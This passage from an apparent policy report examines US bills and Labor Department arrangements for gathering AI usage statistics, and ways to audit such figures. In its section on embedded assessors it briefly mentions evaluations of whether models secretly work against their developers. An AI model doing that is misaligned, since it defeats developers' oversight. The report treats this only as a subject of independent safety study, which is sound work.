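The statistics would show what share of interactions goes to broad tasks such as writing, coding and translation. Companies could break these shares down by state or metropolitan area and by adult age range, and report how they change over time. Under the bill, the Labor Department would set the task categories after consulting the public. Common categories would be useful because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft currently define even coding differently.

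But the bill does not define an "interaction". A company could count messages or conversations, and in the earlier example of ten users, the two counts gave very different shares for coding. The sponsors promised data on "AI uses and users" in their announcement, but the bill does not require companies to report the number of users, whether an interaction was for work, or whether a person or an agent started it. The department could cover some of this in its guidance on reporting formats, but that guidance would be non-binding.

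The 91-day delay is about one quarter of a year, presumably to keep competitors and investors from learning about current business. With this delay, the government would receive data later than OpenAI already publishes it. The October 2026 release of Signals included messages from September, which would have been too recent to submit. The database would therefore not provide the "real-time data" that Budd says policymakers need.

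One clause would require the Bureau of Labor Statistics to set up a working group on publishing better labour-market data broken down by both age and occupation. This would help even if no company took part. The Stanford study of young workers relied on a private company's payroll records, partly because the government's household survey includes few young people in any one occupation.

The bill went to the Senate's labour committee, which does not appear to have voted on it. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, though its sponsors can introduce it again.

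### Who would opt in

*Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as supporters, along with Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the Stanford study. The four companies would probably submit some data. Meta, Amazon and xAI are not on the list. The data would also leave out people who run open-weight models on their own computers, because no provider has logs of their use.

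Workplace accounts are a more serious gap. The bill bars a company from submitting information that its customer contracts forbid it to disclose, including aggregate data if the contract restricts aggregation. It also excludes anything the provider "has contractually defined as confidential". A database about the workforce could therefore consist mostly of data from personal accounts, and a provider could exclude almost any figure through the wording of its own contracts. Honouring contracts is still reasonable, and a business might not buy the product otherwise.

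Employers could submit data themselves. But if a retailer reports its staff's use of ChatGPT and OpenAI submits the same conversations, the database will count them twice. The bill contains no rule against this.

Companies can also be selective about what they send. They submit each kind of data only "as reasonably feasible", so a company could report tasks by state but leave out age ranges, which are relevant to concerns about entry-level jobs.

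The range calculation for donated chats also works when some companies don't report. If the companies that do report handle 70% of all AI interactions, and coding makes up 10% of theirs, coding's share of all interactions could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. With 95% coverage, the range would be 9.5% to 14.5%. But the calculation needs the coverage rate, and the bill does not require companies to report their total traffic.

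The ban on adverse inferences is fair to companies, because a regulator should not treat silence as a sign of guilt when the law allows companies to stay silent. But statisticians have to assume something about the companies that don't report, and the safest assumption may be that they differ from those that do. The clause was probably not meant to forbid that assumption, but its wording is broad enough that a cautious agency might worry it does.

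### What pooling would hide

Suppose one company reports 90 million interactions, 5% of them about coding. A year later its figures are the same, but a second company starts reporting, with 10 million interactions, 35% of them about coding. The pooled share rises from 5% to 8%, so a legislator would see coding's share grow by more than half in a year even though no user had changed their behavior.

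The department would also need both companies' totals to calculate the pooled share correctly, and it might not receive them.

Removing the names also protects confidentiality less than it seems to, because a competitor could still work out the numbers even though outside readers would lose the names. If the database gave totals, the first company could subtract its own 4.5 million coding interactions from the pooled 8 million and learn that its rival had 3.5 million. Statistical agencies usually withhold figures that come from only one or two firms for this reason. With so few large AI companies, they might have to withhold many figures for states and cities.

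The standard way to avoid the false trend is to calculate changes only from companies that reported in both periods, which in the example would correctly show no change. The department could also publish the number of participants and a rough estimate of their share of traffic. The bill doesn't require either step, though it seems to allow both.

### Could anyone detect an error?

Four companies of equal size might each report a coding share of 10%. If one of them updates its classifier, which starts to label spreadsheet formulas as code, and its share doubles, the pooled figure rises to 12.5%, which looks like a believable increase. If the database named the companies, readers would see that only one company's share had changed, and they could compare the jump with that company's own published series.

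Officials could assess the figures better than outsiders could, because they would see each submission separately. But the bill does not require companies to supply error rates, sample sizes or the instructions given to the classifier, and it gives the department no power to inspect the records behind a figure. Outsiders could not get the original submissions through a freedom-of-information request.

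An honest mistake would have no legal consequence. The department would have to determine that a company had misrepresented its data knowingly and willfully, which is hard without access to the company's internal messages. If the department succeeded in court, it could get an order requiring the company to correct the figures or stop submitting them, but it could not get a fine.

Official surveys offer a reasonable precedent for keeping companies' answers confidential. The monthly US jobs figures, for example, don't reveal which employer gave which answer, and this is widely accepted. But those figures come from well over 100,000 employers, so one employer's mistake hardly affects the total. In a pool of four AI companies, one company's mistake can account for the main finding.

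### Criticism of the bill

Public criticism has been mild, and some of it comes from supporters. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, called the bill an important first step but added that "we cannot stop there". The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing*, a briefing from a business research group, warned that participating companies may not represent the economy and that firms may decline to share data if AI's effects on their workforce are sensitive. It also noted that it would still be hard to tell, even with better data, whether AI had caused a change in staffing.

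The bill's findings deserve more criticism than they have had. They state that AI is improving productivity and that its most immediate effects are on tasks, skills and workflows rather than "the wholesale elimination of occupations". Both claims may well be right, but a database that records only tasks will show changes in tasks whatever is happening to jobs, so it could easily appear to confirm what the sponsors already believed.

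### The Labor Department's agreements

The Labor Department is setting up a research hub on AI and work without waiting for a law. The Trump administration told it to do so in the July 2025 AI Action Plan. The department first planned to launch the hub in January, according to its own *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce*. In April 2026 the department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, was still promising a launch in "the coming months", as reported in FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). He wanted the hub to become "the central source of truth" on the subject, and said many of the companies involved had never shared such data publicly or with the federal government.

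In August, Sonderling named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon as companies sharing data, and told Axios that the department had signed memorandums of understanding with "a lot of these tech companies". The data would cover how businesses use AI and where they expect adoption to go, though the latter sounds more like a forecast than a usage statistic.

The 41 partners listed on the Department of Labor's page for the hub hold different kinds of records. Indeed and LinkedIn have job advertisements, Workday and UKG sell personnel software, Mastercard and Ramp see what businesses spend, and Walmart and PepsiCo are large employers. If the department linked some of these records to usage statistics from the AI companies, it could test whether firms that use AI more also hire differently, which published logs cannot show. It is unknown whether the department has permission to link any of them.

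The Department of Labor published its memorandum with the National Science Foundation, *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), but apparently none of its memorandums with companies. Outsiders therefore don't know what data the companies send, how often they send it, or who in the government can see it. Nor do they know whether a company can review findings before release, or stop sharing data if it dislikes them. A company probably could stop, because memorandums of this kind are usually not legally binding.

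Sonderling promised that the findings would be public, but none based on the companies' data seems to have appeared by early December. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) on 27 August, shortly after his announcement. Nothing indicates that it uses data from the agreements, and exposure measures do not normally need usage data.

The public may also distrust the government's findings. Sonderling already expects "more augmentation in jobs", and his department will decide what to publish. President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, accusing her without evidence of rigging the figures. The new commissioner, Brett Matsumoto, is a longtime economist at the bureau who told senators that its decisions should be based on science. Even so, a finding that AI was or wasn't destroying jobs would be more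 convincing if outsiders could read the terms on which the government got the data.

S. 4476 is clearly better than the agreements on this point because, despite its weaknesses, it would put the statistics bureau in charge, set categories in public and require a database.

### Asking employers about jobs

Warner also sponsors a compulsory bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (S. 3108), with the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley. It would make certain companies and federal agencies report how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill*. The reports would be due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Employers would also have to report positions left unfilled, which matters because the evidence so far points to slower hiring of young people more than to layoffs.

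Governments could ask employers how many layoffs and unfilled jobs AI has caused, which usage data doesn't show, but employers may not know. Suppose a company has 100 customer service staff and 20 of them leave during the year. A chatbot now handles the simple questions, and sales have also fallen, so the company replaces only five. How many of the other 15 vacancies are due to AI depends on how many the company would have filled without the chatbot, and managers can only guess. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from a research institute on AI governance, also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

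Employers also have reasons to give slanted answers about AI's role in job cuts. Blaming AI sounds better to investors than blaming weak sales, but worse to workers and legislators. Built In (2025) reported that employers had attributed 48,414 job cuts to AI in 2025 by October, and contrasted this with the Yale finding of almost no effect on jobs. The two are compatible because US employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in an ordinary month. On official forms, employers may instead understate AI's role. New York added a question about automation to its mandatory layoff notices in March 2025, and reportedly none of the hundreds of employers that filed notices in the first few months ticked the box for automation.

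Senator Banks's AI Workforce PREPARE Act (S. 3339) would put a similar question into federal law. Employers would have to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff and estimate the share of losses it caused, according to The Conference Board's *Congress Considers Legislation on AI Labor Impact and Data Collection*. Another provision seems more promising, under which the government would look for affordable ways to give researchers secure access to individual records at the statistical agencies (U.S. Senate, *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*).

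### Improving official surveys

Two other bills would place the duty on agencies. *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Mark Kelly's office, describes a bill that would give several existing surveys a firm basis in law, including those on job openings and on how Americans spend their time. The Census Bureau would have to ask businesses every quarter for ten years about AI adoption and its effects on their workforce, and the Labor and Commerce departments would publish a joint report each year.

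The *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement (AWARE) Act* (2026), a much shorter U.S. House bill from Michigan Republican Tim Walberg, would, as introduced, add AI usage to the subjects on which the Bureau of Labor Statistics must collect "full and complete statistics", starting within 18 months. Its findings mention hiring, wages and new kinds of tasks, but the requirement covers only usage.

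In *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Robert C. "Bobby" Scott*, Scott (2026) opposed the AWARE Act because it would give an underfunded bureau more work without more money. He also argued that it would duplicate a Census Bureau survey of employers that already covers AI and produces results every two weeks. The funding objection is strong, particularly when response rates are falling, and it also applies to S. 4476, which provides no funds. The duplication argument is weaker because a survey of employers reveals little about what individual workers do with AI.

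| Bill | Who supplies the data | Is it compulsory? | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce Transparency Act | AI companies and their business customers | No | Sent to committee in April 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Certain companies and federal agencies | Yes, every quarter | Introduced in late 2025 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Survey respondents; employers making mass layoffs | For the layoff notices | Subcommittee hearing in July 2026 |
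| AI DATA Act | Survey respondents | The agencies must ask | Proposed in 2026 |
| AWARE Act | Not specified | The bureau must collect | House committee approved it in June 2026 |

The committee voted 19 to 14 on the AWARE Act, with one Democrat in favour, according to the CHRO Association's *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts*.

Some of the best suggestions are less ambitious than any of these bills. At the July hearing, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, asked Congress to link firms' survey answers about AI to their hiring and wages, Roll Call reported. She also wanted employers to add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already file. Researchers could then compare firms that use AI with similar firms that don't and see which occupations shrank, without anyone having to decide whether AI had caused a particular vacancy.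 The comparison could still mislead if the two groups of firms differ in other ways, a well-known problem that researchers can partly correct for.

### Powers in other countries

Statistical offices elsewhere already have stronger powers to obtain data held by companies. A 2024 amendment to the EU's statistics law lets Eurostat and national offices request company data for official statistics. This is separate from the access the Digital Services Act gives researchers. In Britain, a 2017 law lets the statistics authority require information from all but small businesses. No office appears to have used either power to produce figures from chatbot logs yet. European governments mostly measure AI use by adding questions to regular surveys of businesses and households.

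Canada's experience shows why an agency might hesitate to use a legal power to demand chat logs. In 2018, Statistics Canada planned to make banks hand over the transactions of about 500,000 people. The agency had a legal mandate and promised to protect the data, but many Canadians were furious when they found out, and it suspended the plan. People would probably react at least as badly to a government demand for their chats. A demand for counts that a company had already aggregated would be much easier to defend.

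### Voluntary or compulsory reporting

Voluntary reporting could start soon. Four of the most important companies already support S. 4476, whereas compulsory bills are likely to meet more business resistance. Definitions are also still changing. If Congress had written a compulsory form in 2024, the form would probably have had no line for agents, which now produce much of the text for some companies' customers. Compulsory reporting could also lead companies to keep conversations they would otherwise delete, unless the law made clear that they did not have to.

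The Conference Board notes that the government already relies on voluntary data, including for O\*NET. For O\*NET, however, the government chooses a sample of workplaces and knows which ones refused, so it can estimate how much the refusals bias the data. O\*NET is a weaker precedent for S. 4476 than it appears, because under the bill companies volunteer instead of being sampled.

One argument for compulsory reporting is that a voluntary system penalises candour. A company that volunteers an embarrassing figure may get bad headlines while its quieter competitors get none. If every company has to report the same thing, that penalty mostly disappears. Compulsory reporting would also include companies that would rather stay out, and it would stop participants from leaving in a year when their figures are bad. It would not make the classifiers more accurate, and a company could still make mistakes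 or interpret the rules in its own favour.

The better design is probably a small set of compulsory statistics. Large AI providers would report total interactions, counts by task, and separate figures for personal accounts, business accounts and agents, using definitions set by the statistics bureau. They would not have to hand over any conversations, and the bureau could pool the figures and delay publishing them to protect commercial secrets. More detailed data, such as age ranges for each city, could stay voluntary until someone shows that it is worth the cost and the risk to privacy.

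None of these five bills in Congress would require AI companies to report usage data. The mandatory reporting in them is limited to employers' layoffs and staffing, and the one bill that would collect usage data from AI companies lets them decline.

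## How a published usage figure could be checked

Whether companies report usage figures voluntarily or under a legal duty, anyone who wants to check one has four questions to answer:

- Did the company draw the sample as it described?
- Do the labels mean what readers think they mean?
- Is the arithmetic right?
- Did the company leave anything out?

Outsiders can use published tables and prompts to test some of the arithmetic and labelling. They would need access to the company's systems to check the sample. Omissions are the hardest to rule out, even with that access. The Imperial College audit of Anthropic's clusters tested privacy rather than accuracy, so it addressed none of these questions.

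### What outsiders can check now

OpenAI Signals is the easiest series to check. Anyone may reuse and adapt the tables in *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), and OpenAI published its classifier prompts with the first version.

| Question | What OpenAI has released | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | A description of the method | Nothing directly |
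| Labels | The prompts | The wording, and how the prompts perform on public chats |
| Arithmetic | Rounded shares with added noise | Whether the tables agree with each other |
| Omissions | A list of exclusions and of the tables it calculated | Only what OpenAI discloses |

The arithmetic check needs three of the tables: each topic's share of messages, the work share within each topic, and the overall work share. They have to satisfy this formula:

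overall work share = Σ (topic's share of messages) × (work share within the topic)

If three topics make up 50%, 30% and 20% of messages, and 20%, 40% and 60% of the messages in those topics are work-related, the overall work share must be 34%. A published figure of 30% would mean at least one table was wrong. With the seven topics in Signals, rounding could explain a gap of about 0.2 percentage points, and the privacy noise is too small to matter.

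OpenAI warns that the shares for a month may not add up to 100%, mainly because of rounding. Rounding to three decimal places changes each share by at most 0.05 percentage points, so it can move the total for seven topics away from 100% by at most 0.35 points.

These checks catch mistakes made while producing the tables, but not any made earlier. If OpenAI had accidentally sampled only weekdays, for example, the tables would all be wrong but still agree with each other.

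Outsiders can verify little about OpenAI's sample, as its daily sampling weights illustrate. OpenAI needs these weights because its logging system has changed over time. A day's weight is its share of the month's messages divided by its share of the sample, so a day with 4% of the messages and 3% of the sample gets a weight of 1.33. OpenAI's maximum weight is 1.5, which means every day had at least two thirds of its proportional share of the sample. This is reassuring, but outsiders can't recalculate the maximum without the daily totals.

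The documentation for version 1.0 lists nine sets of figures for India that OpenAI used for charts but did not release as files. However, an outsider can't tell which analyses OpenAI ran and never mentioned.

### Testing the labels

The easiest test of a classifier is to run its published prompt on public chats such as WildChat, have people label the same messages, and count the disagreements. The tester must use the same model version as the original study and give it the same amount of earlier conversation. This could show, for example, how often the classifier mistakes a student's essay for work.

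The results might not carry over to private chats, and for some questions in Anthropic's pilot they didn't. The test also can't show that the company used the published prompt on its own data. People often can't tell from the text alone whether a message was for work, so a better study would ask consenting users to label their own messages.

Testers could also write conversations whose content they know and check how the company labels them, but they would need the company's help because users never see the labels. The Youth AI Safety Institute could run a similar test of ChatGPT's alerts to parents without OpenAI's help because it could see whether an alert arrived. Without help, testers of usage labels could only look for a change in the published share. On the earlier assumption that OpenAI samples one message in 750,000, they would have to send about 75 million messages to raise a topic's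 share by 0.1 points.

Anthropic cites the same obstacle as one reason it would be hard to plant conversations to make a topic look bigger than it is. This helps protect the figures from manipulation, but it also prevents an honest outsider from testing them secretly.

The company would therefore have to cooperate. An auditor could give it a list that mixes test accounts with the accounts of consenting volunteers, and ask for the label on every message. The company couldn't treat the test messages differently because it wouldn't know which they were. With 500 test messages about work, the auditor could measure a detection rate of 90% to within about 2.6 percentage points.

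Checking rare categories takes far more test accounts. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.05% of users as being in distress, the auditor would need to run it on about 6,000 harmless test accounts and find no mistaken flags. Invented chats are probably also easier to label than real ones.

### A second sample

An auditor inside the company could check the sample by drawing another one. The auditor would write their own sampling program, run it on the full logs for the same month, classify the messages with the same prompt, and compare the results. If both samples contain 100,000 messages and the true share is 30%, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 0.4 percentage points only about one time in 20.

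Timing matters, because an auditor who arrives six months later will be sampling from logs without the chats that users have since deleted.

A second sample labelled by the same classifier will repeat the classifier's mistakes, so the auditor would also need people to read some of the messages under strict confidentiality. Having people read messages is the most intrusive part of any audit. A few hundred messages would be enough to check a common category such as work, but not rare harms.

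The bigger weakness is that the company chooses which database to show the auditor. The table that OpenAI draws its monthly sample from is itself a sample, and an auditor who started there would reproduce any fault in it. It would be better to start from the systems that receive the messages and follow some messages through each filter.

Someone inside the company could also use the history of database queries to see which tables analysts had calculated but never released. That history is about the only possible direct evidence of selective publication.

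### Registering the analysis

Analysts have a lot of freedom in how they define a category. A company that had both Anthropic's 45% for automation and the Stanford group's 18% for Claude working largely alone could publish whichever suited it, and either figure would be accurate.

Registration would prevent a company from choosing its methods and tables after seeing the data. The company would first deposit its prompts, model version, exclusions, dates and planned tables with an outside body. Readers could then compare the plan with the publication and ask about any missing tables.

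Registering an analysis plan in advance works less well for company staff than for medical researchers, who usually register a trial before any patient has taken the drug. Staff may see usage dashboards every day, and nobody can prove that they hadn't looked at the data before registering a plan. Companies could address this by registering plans for months that haven't happened yet. OpenAI has partly done so by accident. It used the same prompts for the first version of Signals as for its September 2025 paper, so the questions were public before users sent the messages from October 2025 onward. But it did not commit to a list of tables.

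Registration doesn't reveal a bad sample or a false number, and it doesn't fix a poor question.

### Comparison with independent panels

A panel of people who share their browsing or chat histories gives a second estimate that is independent of the company. It is the only method in this section that can show how the company's users differ from everyone else. If a company reported that usage had doubled while a good panel showed no change, somebody should find out why the two differ.

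Panels are too imprecise to catch small errors, and panels of donated chats are less precise than they look. Messages from one person resemble each other, so 100 messages from each of 300 people are worth much less than 30,000 messages from 30,000 people. The standard correction divides the number of messages by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of messages per person, and ρ is the correlation between messages from the same person. If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 20.8, and the 30,000 messages carry about as much information as 1,440 independent ones. The margin of error on an estimate that 30% of messages are work-related then rises from 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points.

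Refusals and differences in definition also add errors, so a five-point gap between a panel and Signals would only be a reason to investigate.

### Committing to the logs

A company could also prove that it hasn't altered its logs since a given date. The method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same fingerprint as the original.

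1. The company adds some random characters to each log, so that outsiders can't test guesses at short messages, and computes its fingerprint.
2. It joins the fingerprints in pairs, computes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until only one is left.
3. It publishes that last fingerprint, say once a day. This is the commitment.
4. Months later, an auditor picks a log at random. The company shows the log, its random characters and the fingerprints needed to recalculate the published one.

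For a billion logs, the auditor needs only 30 extra fingerprints, because halving a billion 30 times leaves about one. If the company has changed a word, the result won't match.

In the New York Times case, the publishers allege that OpenAI replaced millions of the conversations they had selected. If OpenAI had published a commitment before the dispute, the court's experts could have tested that claim. No chatbot company appears to publish such commitments yet.

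Users can still delete their chats. The company then destroys the text and the random characters, and the remaining fingerprint reveals nothing about the chat. A dishonest company could hide an awkward log by recording it as deleted, though an auditor might notice if deletions were unusually common.

A commitment does not prove that the logs were complete when the company made it. Conversations that the company left out beforehand have no fingerprint, and invented conversations have perfectly good ones. Receipts would help with the missing conversations. Each user's app could check that the user's own chats were in that day's commitment. If the company omitted a fraction *f* of conversations and users checked *n* random ones, the chance of catching at least one omission would be:

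1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a company leaves 1% of users' records out of its count, 300 users checking for their own records have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This assumes that the company doesn't know who will check. If it did, it could avoid detection by omitting only the records of people who never check.

### Proving which program ran

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to see inside. The hardware can also issue a signed fingerprint of the program it is running, a process called attestation. In principle, a company could use this to prove that an approved program had read its logs and released only a table.

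*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a working system that Google uses to find out what people record with Recorder, the voice memo app on its Pixel phones.

1. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a policy that names the programs allowed to process it. Before uploading anything, it checks that the policy and the software that manages the keys are in a public log.
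2. The key manager, which runs in protected hardware, gives decryption keys only to the programs named in the policy.
3. Inside the protected hardware, a small open model sorts each transcript into a topic, such as a business meeting or a reminder.
4. Another program counts the topics and adds noise, and Google receives only the noisy counts.

The key manager also records how often a program has used each upload, so Google can't keep rerunning the analysis until the noise averages out. Restarting the system to wipe that record would destroy the keys as well. Anyone can inspect the source code and rebuild the programs to confirm that they match the public log.

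*PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a similar deployment. The operators release the protected code for audit along with its fingerprint, and each phone checks that it is connected to that code before it sends any data.

Google designed its proof to establish privacy, which requires less than proving accuracy would. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* explains that the access policy fixes the noise settings but not the labelling step, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever prompt the model is given. Lagzdin and Ramage present this as an advantage, since developers can change the prompt frequently. It is a serious gap for someone checking a usage figure, because the prompt that decides what counts as a business meeting could change without breaking the proof. Google has published the configuration it runs in Recorder, but a stronger system would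 also include fingerprints of the prompt and the model in the policy.

Fake uploads could also distort the figure, because the noise that protects users' privacy doesn't keep the counts accurate. If 30% of 10,000 real transcripts were about work, adding 1,000 fake ones about work would raise the share to 36%.

The hardware also can't show that the uploads were complete. Recorder sends only a subset of transcripts, from people who have switched on a setting called "Improve for everyone". Google's ordinary servers then pass the encrypted files to the protected programs. These servers can't read the files, but they could lose some without the proof revealing it. A signed statement that the right program ran on 10,000 transcripts could therefore be true even if another 5,000 never reached the program.

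The two descriptions of the system also differ on what the noise protects. Lagzdin and Ramage call the guarantee "user-level", while the technical paper treats each upload as a separate unit. The two descriptions agree only if each phone uploads once in the period.

Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, note that researchers regularly find ways to infer what is happening inside protected hardware, for instance from patterns of memory access. Their newer design for Google adds encryption that lets a server sum the phones' answers without decrypting any single one, so a hardware flaw alone would not expose anybody. The design computes sums, so it suits counts that the phone has already prepared, but it wouldn't let a language model read an encrypted conversation.

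Unlike Recorder, most chatbots already process conversations in readable form on the company's servers, so the company could attest to its statistics program and still keep another copy of every chat. Google has extended protected hardware to the chips that run its larger cloud models, so a chatbot could in principle answer users and count their requests entirely inside such hardware. That would be a much larger change than publishing a fingerprint once a day.

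### How far outside assessors now reach

Outside assessors gained much better access to AI companies in late 2026, though not to check usage statistics. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported that the team's six researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, including customer data. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

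METR's assignment is to assess risks, incidents and safety practices. The announced terms do not cover the Economic Index or any other usage statistic. METR's October assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research comes closest, but it concerns Anthropic's staff rather than its customers.

In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR would have had less basis for that disagreement if it had seen only the public version of the risk report.

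OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Training data, test results, records of OpenAI's internal use |
| Goodfire | Faults that appear during training | The internal workings of models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, training transcripts, monitoring records |
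| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Test designs, transcripts from training and testing |

As OpenAI and the assessors describe them, the four assignments don't cover usage statistics. The transcripts come from training, testing and OpenAI's own use of its models, so the assessors would have no reason to see how Signals samples customers' messages.

Their access is also narrower than METR's at Anthropic. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasted the pilot with Sam Altman's promise of "employee level" access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that its six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

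Some of these terms would suit an audit of usage figures. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and can take disputes to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), stresses its right to explain the limits of its work in public. But it would be a problem that Apollo, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told an auditor on these terms that a filter had been dropping long conversations, the auditor might be unable to publish this without OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence.

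Extending METR's access at Anthropic to usage figures would probably be the quickest way to get a real audit, because the laptops and contracts are already in place. But METR is also one of Anthropic's partners in the usage pilot, so it would be checking a system that its own study relies on.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects more broadly that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's powers. Gyges argues that METR's people would probably have to recuse themselves under the standards that apply to accountants. The point about revocation is the strongest. Anthropic compares the arrangement to examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

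### How accountants and statisticians do it

When financial auditors check a company's private records, they test separately for false entries and missing entries. To find false entries, they pick items in the accounts and ask for the invoice or delivery note behind each one. To find missing entries, they start from the delivery notes and check whether each one reached the accounts. An auditor who samples only from a chatbot company's log database is testing for false entries but not for conversations missing from the database.

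Auditors are also supposed to get confirmation from someone other than the client. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion it had reported holding in Asian banks turned out not to exist. Its auditor had reportedly gone years without asking one of the banks directly about the money. For chat logs, the equivalent is to ask users and business customers for their own records.

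Auditors have a conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them, but listed companies are required to have an auditor, and regulators inspect the auditors' work. AI companies have no comparable duty to have their usage statistics checked.

Statistical agencies rely more on outside totals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects its monthly jobs survey once a year against unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly every employee. The correction for March 2024 lowered the job count by almost 600,000, or about 0.4%. The Census Bureau interviews a small share of households a second time to check the first interview. It also lets approved researchers work with confidential records in secure data centres, where they can rerun others' analyses.

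AI companies have no equivalent of the insurance records for most of their traffic, but they do have billing records. API customers pay by the amount of text processed, and both they and the company track that amount. An auditor could compare the amount of text a company billed for with the amount in its logs to measure how much is missing, including text from customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep any. This check wouldn't cover free accounts, which generate no bills, and most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it.
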